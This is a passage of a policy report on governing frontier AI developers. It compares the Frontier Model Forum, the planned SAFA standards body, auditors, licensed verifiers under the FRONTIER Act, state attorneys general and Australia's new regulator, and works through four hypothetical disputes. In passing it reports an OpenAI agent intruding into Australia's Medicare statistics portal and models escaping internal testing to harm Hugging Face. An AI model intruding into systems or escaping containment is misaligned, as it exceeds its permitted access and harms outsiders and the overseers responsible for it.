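| Preference for government testers | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted a body with federal oversight | That members would leave judging to the government too |

The Forum's founding purpose explains how it began, but cannot be the main obstacle to its becoming a tribunal, because the members wrote that purpose and their representatives could rewrite it. In July 2023 none of the founders had published a safety framework, so there were no promises of that kind to judge. But associations take on new work when their members want them to. The chemical industry's trade body, for example, was more than a century old when it launched Responsible Care.

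The lack of a common code may not explain the lack of a tribunal either. The Forum has had a workstream on safety frameworks and a mandate to support standards, which its members could have used to start on a code. They may have no code because nobody wanted to be held to one.

xAI's absence explains little about past disputes. A Forum tribunal could not have heard the complaint about xAI's missed deadline, but it could have heard the complaints about Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The absence matters more to future promises. Anthropic gave up its pause pledge partly because its rivals were pressing ahead, and a member might give the same reason for refusing a panel whose rulings did not apply to xAI.

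#### Rivals as judges

Meta has come closest to saying that it does not want others to judge it. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that the company thinks each developer should take responsibility for its own products, with no private or public body governing them all. Meta has a representative on the Forum's board, so its view matters there.

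Other developers seem more open to inspection. Elon Musk proposed that competing companies test each other's models before release. Fladgate reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have been negotiating a cross-testing agreement under which each would guarantee not to keep the other's data. However, a company that finds a flaw in a rival's model under such an agreement can only report it. The rival still decides what to do, whereas a tribunal would take that decision away. The negotiations show that two members will let a competitor look for problems, but not whether either would accept a competitor's ruling.

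#### Findings as evidence in court

The Forum says in its 2026 brief that the value of information sharing "erodes quickly" if companies fear a regulatory penalty, a competitive disadvantage or legal liability. It also advises against sharing arrangements that accidentally trigger a duty to report to the government, because companies would then share less.

The Forum was writing about the exchange of information, but its argument applies even more strongly to rulings. If a Forum panel had found that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its framework required, it would have given California's Attorney General much of a case under SB 53. British drug companies' code also overlaps with the law, but the MHRA leaves most advertising complaints to the industry's own system. AI companies have no such assurance, so until a state agreed to hold back while a tribunal dealt with a complaint,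 a member would risk being penalised twice for the same lapse.

This is probably the best explanation of why the Forum has stayed as it is. It is also a reasonable argument for keeping a tribunal out of the Forum, since engineers would stop sending reports if they thought a panel might use them against their employer. INPO keeps its plant ratings private for similar reasons.

#### Government testers

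Several members have called for a public body. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wanted the US government to establish formal safety standards and a regulator. The government already tests some models through CAISI, though people in the industry doubt that CAISI has the money or expertise to examine the most advanced ones. CAISI has also lacked stable leadership. *Indian American Arvind Raman named Trump's AI safety chief* (Mullick, 2026) reports that Raman replaced the director who resigned in July.

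A preference for government testers would explain why the Forum does not run a testing laboratory, but it explains much less about why the Forum does not judge developers' safety commitments. If CAISI found that a model could build a certain kind of cyberattack, someone would still have to decide whether the developer had promised to withhold such a model.

### The antitrust question

Competitors that agree on how to run their businesses can break US antitrust law even if they mean well, and enforcing the agreement through a private tribunal can strengthen the case against them. In 1941 the Supreme Court upheld an order against the Fashion Originators' Guild, whose members refused to sell dresses to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The Guild held trials, heard appeals and fined members who broke its rules, and the Court counted this against it.

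A later case is closer to what an AI panel would do. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers, a non-profit, writes a safety code for boilers. An executive at the leading maker of a boiler safety device was vice-chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted part of the code. He helped draft a question to the subcommittee, and the chairman's reply implied that a newcomer's competing device was unsafe. The leading company's sales staff then used the reply against the newcomer. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the Society itself liable.

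If rivals ordered an AI company to withdraw a model for six weeks, the company would have an obvious antitrust case against them and the Forum. The legal risk depends on what the companies do together. Warning each other about jailbreaks is safest, because it restricts nobody's sales. A common testing standard is riskier, because it could favor the companies that wrote it. An agreed delay or suspension is riskiest, because it keeps a product off the market. The Forum's sharing agreement covers only the safest of these activities, yet the Forum still built a legal structure around it to comply with antitrust law.

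Ferguson, the FTC chairman, was suspicious of requests for antitrust waivers like Amodei's because AI companies were also lobbying for new regulation. He warned that people could see this as "moat digging", where established companies use the rules to keep competitors out.

OpenAI appears to think that it can do a lot without a waiver. It confirmed in September that it was working with Google and Anthropic on a standards body, while also negotiating the cross-testing agreement with Anthropic, and the companies do not seem to have been waiting for a waiver on either project. Anthropic joined both, despite Amodei's request. This is evidence only about standards and testing by consent, because neither project, as reported, included a penalty for a company that broke the rules.

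So Ferguson's suspicion and OpenAI's apparent confidence may both be reasonable. The companies can probably publish standards and test each other's models under existing law, particularly if outsiders take part and the rules do not shut out newcomers. They would need much firmer legal protection to suspend a rival's model. FINRA has more of that protection because the SEC supervises it, and courts have often cited such supervision in shielding the rules of stock exchanges and broker associations from antitrust suits. A voluntary body without a government supervisor would lack that defence.

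### From Hassabis's proposal to the White House Accord

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published a plan for the United States to set up a federally overseen standards body, modelled on FINRA, to test the most powerful models before release. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Demis Hassabis calls for testing of AI models by Standards Body* quotes the details. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The industry would provide most of the funding, which would have to cover world-class staff and the computing power for large-scale tests.

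The proposal depended on the government. The White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, but the order stalled. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, attributes this to a lack of support inside the Trump administration. The fullest account, 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, also points to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before it did anything more. Congress was moving slowly ahead of the November elections.

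Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a standards body before Amodei published his essay on slowing development on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the talks three days after the essay and said the idea came from Hassabis, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight. Hassabis had wanted the government to oversee the body, but the companies would now run it themselves, under the working name Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

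Five days later President Trump and executives from six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Indian business publication People Matters, the companies committed to internal controls to monitor models, dedicated oversight teams, independent external audits and board oversight. They also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Srikanth Velamakanni, who chairs the Indian technology association Nasscom, saw the Accord as mainly a push for self-policing, and called voluntary approaches in general necessary but "woefully insufficient".

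The three groups have different members.

| Company | Forum member | Planning SAFA | Signed the Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | No |
| Nvidia | No | No | Yes |
| xAI | No | No | Yes |

The Accord got xAI and Meta to sign the same promises about oversight, which the Forum had not managed to do. They probably signed because the promises are general and the president invited them. Even the three companies that planned SAFA do not always act together, since Google was the only one of them to stay out of the Paris Call.

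### What SAFA would do

The reported plans for SAFA cover the four jobs of an oversight body unevenly.

| Job | SAFA's reported role |
|---|---|
| Writing standards | Rules for testing before release, for reporting safety incidents and for carrying out the companies' existing pledges |
| Testing products | Support for outside testers; the working group had not decided whether SAFA would also run tests |
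| Auditing conduct | Qualifications for independent auditors |
| Judging disputes | None reported |

The work on existing pledges is the most useful part for a future tribunal. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), another Chinese account, describes a plan to turn the companies' voluntary commitments into concrete standards of practice. A SAFA standard could settle the wording disputed in the GPT-5.3-Codex case for all three companies before the next release, so that an outside group could cite one text instead of three.

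Rules on incident reports would also give a tribunal evidence it now lacks, and might create disputes about late or incomplete reports. The auditor qualifications may come too late for the first audits, because the companies that signed the White House Accord agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026, while SAFA's planners hoped to launch between then and early 2027.

The working group disagreed about testing. Some members thought that CAISI could not keep up with increasingly complex models and wanted to add tests to the ones it already runs. Nobody had settled how CAISI and SAFA would divide the work. If SAFA tested models and later judged complaints, it would be ruling on its own measurements, so it would need separate staff for each job.

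SAFA's coverage was also unsettled. The planners did not expect to evaluate Meta or many open-source developers in the first round, although those companies could face SAFA's standards later if their models became capable enough. SAFA would write the benchmarks that determine which models are covered, so the founding companies would control the membership threshold, an arrangement both Thomas and Hoefer would avoid. Some people in the industry also fear that this would leave open-source developers following standards they had no part in writing.

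The names under discussion suggest that the planners wanted leaders from outside the companies. They approached Sriram Krishnan, who advised the White House on AI policy until June 2026, about becoming chief executive. They also discussed Arati Prabhakar, a former White House science adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state. For scientific adviser they considered Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Christiano would have a conflict of interest if a complaint concerned OpenAI, and Barnes might have one if it concerned METR's tests. The planners had not yet contacted everyone on the list.

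SAFA's largest gap is that, as Stan noted, nobody had set out its enforcement powers. A body modelled on FINRA but without penalties would copy FINRA's rule-writing without its means of making brokers follow the rules.

It is unclear whether SAFA had opened by December 2026. The detailed reports date from late September and describe a plan with no confirmed leader or membership rules. In late November, Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* still described who could enforce rules for AI agents as unsettled. A report that SAFA is running would be more convincing if it named the chief executive and members and cited a published standard.

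### Why the three companies did not enlarge the Forum

In principle, the Forum could have done much of SAFA's planned work, because it already has a mandate to support standards, a workstream on safety frameworks and a system for exchanging secrets. None of the reports on SAFA explains why the companies set up a new body instead, so any explanation is an inference, but three are plausible.

The simplest explanation concerns control. Siviq's data show that the Forum has one class of voting members. If each of the six has one vote and a majority decides, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic need a fourth vote. Meta would probably not supply it, given Zuckerberg's views, so they would need Amazon or Microsoft. A new body lets the three companies write the first rules themselves, but its standards will bind only half of the Forum's members at first, unless others join.

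The companies may also have wanted to protect the Forum's information sharing. A member has less reason to describe a weakness in its safeguards to an association that certifies auditors and decides whether companies are meeting their pledges. But protecting information sharing would not have required a new organisation. The British drug industry's trade association set up the PMCPA to run its code at arm's length, and the Forum could have created a similar unit with its own staff and files.

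A body run by its members' representatives looks less independent than one led by a former government official. Hassabis wanted outside experts on the board, while the Forum's board comes entirely from its members. The Forum could have added independent directors, but a body with a new name is easier to present to a sceptical public. According to 李, someone who had worked with the Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding another institution, which may not solve the problem.

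There may be no tribunal yet because a panel needs a code, and SAFA would have to write one first. Or the companies may want shared standards without anyone ruling on whether they have met them. The reported plans are consistent with both explanations.

The companies' plans are weak evidence that a tribunal could not work for frontier AI. A tribunal would judge the same companies that are designing SAFA, so their choices mainly show what they would accept without being forced. They were willing to consider common tests, incident reports and qualified auditors, all of which a tribunal would need. When they made their original plan for stronger oversight, they expected the government to be part of it.

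## Choosing a body for each kind of dispute

Auditors, regulators and prosecutors can deal with some of the same complaints against frontier developers as tribunals can, and a few of them have legal powers that no industry body has. The best choice depends on the complaint. Checking whether a report was late only requires comparing dates, but checking whether a model could help someone build a weapon requires specialists with access to dangerous files.

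### Five steps for sorting a complaint

1. Classify the dispute. It may concern a date, the meaning of a promise, a measurement or a change to the promise.
2. Ask whether public facts can settle it.
3. If they can't, ask who may safely see the evidence.
4. Ask how soon the answer has to come.
5. Choose a body that can see the evidence, answer in time and make the developer act on the answer.

Complaints that combine several questions are better split between bodies. The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex included one question about a clause and another about the model's autonomy, so two bodies could each have taken one.

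*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), separates compliance (whether a developer follows its published framework) from adequacy (whether the framework is good enough). A tribunal that applies each developer's own text can rule only on compliance. If a complaint is really about a weak promise, the tribunal should decline it and explain why, because the public could mistake a finding of "no breach" for approval of the promise.

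### The alternatives and their legal standing

| Body | Who decides | Who pays | What follows an adverse finding | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent auditor in Illinois | An auditor chosen by the developer | The developer | Publication, and perhaps a fine if the attorney general acts | Signed into law, with audits from January 2028 |
| Federally licensed verifier | A verifier hired by the developer | The developer | Possible fines, or suspension of the model if the danger is imminent | Bill before Congress |
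| Embedded evaluator | The evaluator reports and the developer decides | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | Voluntary pledges |
| State attorney general | The attorney general, then a court | The state, with fees from developers in Illinois | In Illinois, up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat | In force in California, and in Illinois from January 2027 |
| Australia's new regulator | The regulator, with technical help from a government institute | Not yet announced | "Significant penalties" | Announced, with no draft law |
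| Competing private bodies | The body that the developer joins | Probably the developer | Loss of protection from some lawsuits | Proposal |

#### Auditors and licensed verifiers

Illinois passed the first state law that requires frontier developers to hire auditors. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) noted in July that neither California nor New York required independent audits. The Illinois audit covers the developer's internal controls and its compliance with the law, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

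In the Senate's version of the text, published by the Illinois General Assembly, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The developer may not make the fee depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The auditor describes any breach and recommends improvements but can't order anything.

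Annual audits are also slow, since a breach the day after one could go unreported for a year. Developers choose their auditors and may prefer lenient ones. ARI would send all fees through a fund run by the regulator, cap the share of a verifier's revenue from any one developer, and make verifiers rotate.

Two Californian bills from 2025 took different approaches. SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and a certificate would have helped a developer defend itself against some injury lawsuits. AB 1405 would have made AI auditors enrol with a state agency and let the public report auditors' misconduct. Legislators often rewrite such bills before a vote, so the 2025 texts show the two designs but are not a reliable guide to current Californian law.

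The bipartisan federal FRONTIER Act would put two layers of checks on the biggest companies. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need an annual compliance audit. One with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its safeguards were adequate. The bill counts safeguards as adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which a panel of lawyers could not judge by reading a framework.

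A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last up to 90 days and could be extended only with a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day. A developer earning $1 billion a month takes in about $33 million a day, so the fine alone might not deter it, but a wilful breach would also be a crime.

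The U.S. House bill would also require the government to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards. The verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had spotted the problem and recommended a fix that the developer ignored.

It is less clear that a verifier could make a developer obey. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported in June that an earlier draft did not give verifiers this power, although a Trahan aide promised that the introduced bill would. That bill requires a new Under Secretary of Commerce to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, so much would depend on that official.

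Supporters like this flexibility. King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, praises the bill for licensing verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, likes the competition between verifiers. Critics focus on the office that would run the scheme. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* argues that the bill does too little to set it up. The blogger Zvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, warned that nobody could enforce the law if the Under Secretary lost interest, because the bill would permanently displace state rules. This is partly wrong, since state attorneys general who opted in could seek the same fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, but they would still depend on federal rules and licences.

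#### Evaluators inside the company

In his September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Dario Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI developers. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it.

An embedded evaluator could notice that a company had skipped a test while there was still time to run it. No other body in the table, except perhaps a licensed verifier, would find out so early. But if the contract lets the evaluator report only to the company's managers, the company still decides for itself whether it has kept its commitments.

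A developer could strengthen its pledge by writing it into its published safety framework. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks, so ending the arrangement without amending the framework could break the law. ARI prefers government staff for this job, with a standing team examining each developer, following the model of the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks.

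#### State attorneys general

Illinois leaves enforcement entirely to its attorney general. Latham & Watkins gives the maximum penalty as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A model earning $1 billion a month would bring in $1 million in about 45 minutes and $3 million in a little over two hours. Developers will pay proportional fees towards the cost of running the Act, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*.

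The Illinois Act expressly bars private citizens from suing, and according to Wilson Sonsini, so does New York's law. California also lets only its attorney general seek fines, but employees there can sue if their company retaliates against them for reporting a danger. If an attorney general ignores an outside group's complaint, the group therefore has few other places to take it, so a tribunal would be most useful to such groups.

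Attorneys general have better sources than a tribunal would. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that in Illinois, employees who work on safety incidents can call a hotline at the attorney general's office. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to employees who use it. A tribunal could ask members to protect people who brought it evidence, but could not give those people a right to sue.

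#### Australia's regulator

On 10 November 2026 Australia announced a regulator that would deal only with frontier AI. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the regulator would impose penalties while the country's AI Safety Institute carried out independent assessments. A developer would therefore dispute a fine with the regulator and a test result with the institute.

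An OpenAI agent intruded into the Medicare statistics portal in June. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the government in September, by writing to a general inbox that staff check once a day. OpenAI's handling of the intrusion shows why a voluntary system looked inadequate. The new rules would make rapid notification compulsory. A government review also suggested criminal penalties for the worst breaches and a separate offence for a company that fails to take reasonable steps to stop its model doing harm.

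Most of the detail about Australia's planned AI safety regulator is missing. Piper Alderman lists the definition of a frontier company, the size of the penalties and the start date among the open questions. Mayger (2026) reports in *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* that officials were still writing the bills. The head of the Australian Computer Society asked where the government would find people able to do the testing.

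#### Competing private bodies

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a market in private regulators. A government commission would license several of them, and each would write its own standards. A developer could join whichever regulator it liked. The regulator would audit the developer once a year, and in return the developer would be protected from tort lawsuits (claims for compensation) over harm caused by people who misused its models. The proposal draws heavily on a paper by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which is a developer that such a regulator might oversee.

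A developer that broke its body's standards could lose the protection, and it would lose it for reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct. To stop developers from choosing the most lenient body, the commission could revoke a negligent body's licence, which would remove the protection from every company that body had certified.

The threat of revoking a body's licence works badly in a small industry. If five developers were split between two bodies, revoking one body's licence could expose two or three developers to lawsuits because of one company's failure. A commission might hesitate to do that, and the developers would know it. But the shared penalty would give each member a reason to watch the others, much as a shared reputation would.

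The liability protection Ball proposes as an incentive covers only misuse by customers. He would keep ordinary liability for a developer whose model escaped during internal testing and harmed outsiders, which is roughly what OpenAI's models did to Hugging Face. Losing the protection would therefore make no difference to the developer in a dispute of that kind.

### How much the government has to do

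Three proposals differ in how they divide the work between public and private bodies. Nguyen and colleagues wrote theirs for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), which takes no position of its own. Frazier (2026) wrote *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

| | CFR article | Cato article | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standards | A body with no industry money | Competing private bodies, above a minimum set by CAISI | The government, with advice from industry |
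| Who tests | Independent institutions such as RAND, working with civil-rights groups | Private bodies, each under a federal agency | The government, perhaps joined later by private verifiers |
| Who can stop a release | Left open | A federal agency, or a private body subject to prompt agency review | The government, with quick review by a court |

Frazier proposes one private body for cyber risks, answering to the federal cybersecurity agency, and another for biological risks, answering to the health department. He accepts private testing and auditing but thinks the government should make coercive decisions, partly for constitutional reasons. Courts have let private organisations help to regulate only when public officials keep the final say, and an organisation needs more supervision the more power it has to bind companies that never agreed to be bound.

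Frazier also points to the history of FINRA's predecessors. In the 1930s the SEC's chairman, William O. Douglas, said the government would keep a shotgun behind the door and hope never to use it. By 1975 Congress had given the SEC much more control over the rules and penalties. Frazier sees this shift as a warning, because closer supervision brings back the delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid. ARI would put the government in charge of every binding decision from the start, which is the outcome Frazier fears.

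Their disagreement is largely about where the expertise can be found. Frazier thinks existing government institutions are poorly equipped to evaluate frontier models. ARI thinks the government can keep enough experts to do the hardest work, and that there is no healthy market in private verifiers today. Both may be right about the present, in which case either plan would begin short of staff. Nguyen and colleagues propose that the companies lend technical talent to build shared testing tools, and that any new body admit that confidence in its early evaluations is only provisional.

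A voluntary tribunal that publishes rulings falls on the private side of Frazier's line. If it could suspend a model from the whole market, he would want an agency to confirm the suspension.

### Four disputes

The invented disputes below each resemble one of the public disputes from 2025 and 2026.

| | Late safety report | Ambiguous promise | Contested threshold | Rewritten pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
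| Kind of question | A date | The meaning of words | A measurement | A change to the text |
| Do public facts settle it? | Yes | Mostly | No | Yes, but they may show no breach |
| Who may see the evidence? | Anyone | Anyone, for the wording | Vetted specialists | Anyone |
| How soon? | Within weeks | Before the next release | Within days | Before the release |
| Best body | Tribunal | Tribunal | Tester and regulator | Regulator with minimum standards |

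#### A late safety report

A developer promises a safety report with every release. It makes a model available on 1 March, labelled "experimental", and publishes the report on 24 March. The 23-day delay is easy to verify, so the only question is whether an experimental model counts as released.

The Illinois text requires a report at or before deployment, which includes making a model available to others for use. The definition excludes access given mainly for research or evaluation, so the developer of a public preview might argue that the public was evaluating the model. A tribunal could rule on that argument in a few weeks, and the ruling would apply to every later preview. An attorney general could fine the developer instead but would probably have more urgent cases.

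A complaint's classification can change during the process. If the report was late because the developer had not finished the tests, the complaint should go back to the first step as a dispute about conduct, and an auditor should look at the test records.

#### An ambiguous promise

A developer promises in its framework to get outside testing before every "major release", then ships an upgrade without it and says the upgrade was minor. The framework and the announcement are public, and the panel can check how the developer has used the word "major" before.

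The tribunal is the best choice for disputes over what a commitment means because it can set one interpretation for every company. Five auditors working for five companies might read the same word in five ways. A prosecutor would struggle because Illinois exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith from its ban on misleading claims, and an ambiguous promise often fits that description. A tribunal panel could rule that the upgrade was major and impose no penalty, provided the company followed the ruling next time. Opus models arrive about two months apart, so the panel would need to rule within perhaps 30 days.

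If the developer had defined "major" by a gain in capability, the panel could still interpret the definition but would need a tester to measure the gain.

#### A contested threshold

Ten days before a planned release, an embedded evaluator concludes that a model crosses the developer's threshold for biological weapons, but the developer disagrees. The evidence includes dangerous answers from the model that only vetted specialists should read, and the dispute has to be settled within days.

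A small tribunal is poorly suited to urgent disputes over a model's release. Its members may lack the expertise, it would need time to agree on secure procedures, and a voluntary body may have no power to delay the release. Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed verifier who thought the danger was imminent could refer the model within 72 hours, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend it. ARI's proposal would go further by halting development or deployment whenever the adequacy of a safeguard was in dispute. It would also let officials issue an immediate emergency order, which would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it.

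A 45-day halt would cost the developer of a model earning $1 billion a month about $1.5 billion in revenue. If the halt were certain to prevent an accident that would do $50 billion of damage, it would be worth that cost whenever the chance of the accident was above 3%. Specialists can estimate that chance, but officials who answer to the public should decide whether 2% is low enough to accept.

Neither plan is law. ARI's blueprint claims that the Trump administration already regularly prevents releases based on unspecified criteria. If so, a dispute like this one would probably end in private talks between the company and federal officials, with no published reasons. A tribunal could still examine the developer's conduct later, such as whether its staff had passed on the evaluator's warning.

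#### A pledge rewritten before release

A developer might promise to wait for outside testers to approve each model, delete that promise from its framework on 1 March, and on 8 March release a model that the testers have not finished examining. A tribunal bound by the text in force at release would find no breach, even though both versions of the framework are available.

The disclosure laws leave a gap here. The Illinois text gives a developer 30 days to publish a significant change and its justification, so the public might not see either until 31 March, more than three weeks after the release. The FRONTIER Act has a similar limit for the justification. A complainant could argue that the developer's old text binds it until the new one is public, and a tribunal would be well placed to decide that. But a careful developer could avoid the argument by publishing on 1 March.

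A regulator with minimum standards could do more, since a company could not lower them by rewriting its commitments. ARI would review the standards regularly and never let the level of protection fall. Between reviews, a company could still drop a pledge that went beyond the federal minimum.

An industry code could deal with much of the problem by delaying when weaker promises take effect. With releases about 60 days apart, a delay of 90 days from publication would normally mean that at least one model came out under the old promise. A tribunal could enforce this rule by comparing dates. Developers would have to accept the rule first, though. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge because rivals were not bound, which suggests that some developers would refuse to sign unless all of them did.

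### Repairing a tribunal

The tribunal handles disputes over late reports and ambiguous promises well, because everyone can see the evidence and a published interpretation helps in later cases. But such disputes may be too rare for a panel to stay experienced, and rivals would still be judging one another. Four changes would each address a different defect.

| Change | Defect it answers | What it leaves unsolved |
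|---|---|---|
| Independent panellists | Rivals judge each other | Few independent people understand the evidence |
| Jurisdiction over smaller lapses | Too few cases | Practice with measurements |
| A caseload shared with other industries | An idle and expensive staff | Precedent on AI |
| A government supervisor | Members can leave or ignore a ruling | Political pressure and delay |

#### Independent panellists

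Outside panellists solve the problem only if they have no stake in a developer. Ball suggests making staff sell their shares, keeping people with recent industry jobs off the boards of the private bodies he proposes, and limiting the proportion of staff who come from the industry. A tribunal could adopt the first two rules for its voting members and still let former engineers advise them. These rules matter more in a dispute over test records than in the dispute over the word "major", which a retired judge could decide.

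#### Smaller lapses

Public deadlines would be a good source of small cases. If five developers each had to publish a report for each of four releases a year, plus an annual audit summary, there would be 25 deadlines a year. If they missed one in ten, the tribunal would get an average of 2.5 cases a year, and the chance of a year without any would be about 8%, compared with 37% if the average were one case a year. The code would have to treat a missed deadline as a breach even if it harmed no one.

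#### A shared caseload

An AI panel could be part of a body that already hears other complaints. The PMCPA's income of £3.06 million is about £30,000 for each of the 100 complaints that went ahead in 2025. An AI case that cost ten times as much would add £300,000 to the budget of a body that size, whereas a separate AI tribunal with similar staff might spend £3 million on the same case.

The host would supply experienced chairs, case managers and an appeal procedure, but no one who could interpret a virology test. Its rulings on newsletters would also give no guidance on capability thresholds. The arrangement therefore suits disputes over dates and wording much better than disputes over measurements. The host's existing members might also object to sharing a name with the AI industry.

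#### A government supervisor

INPO, the nuclear operators' inspectorate, needed the government regulator's backing when its warnings failed, but SAFA's planners have gone ahead without such backing. Government supervision adds delay. Frazier would have Congress limit it by setting fixed deadlines for agency review and deciding in advance whether a model may stay on sale, with interim safeguards, during an appeal. Deadlines would not help if the agency had no staff or the president wanted a particular result.
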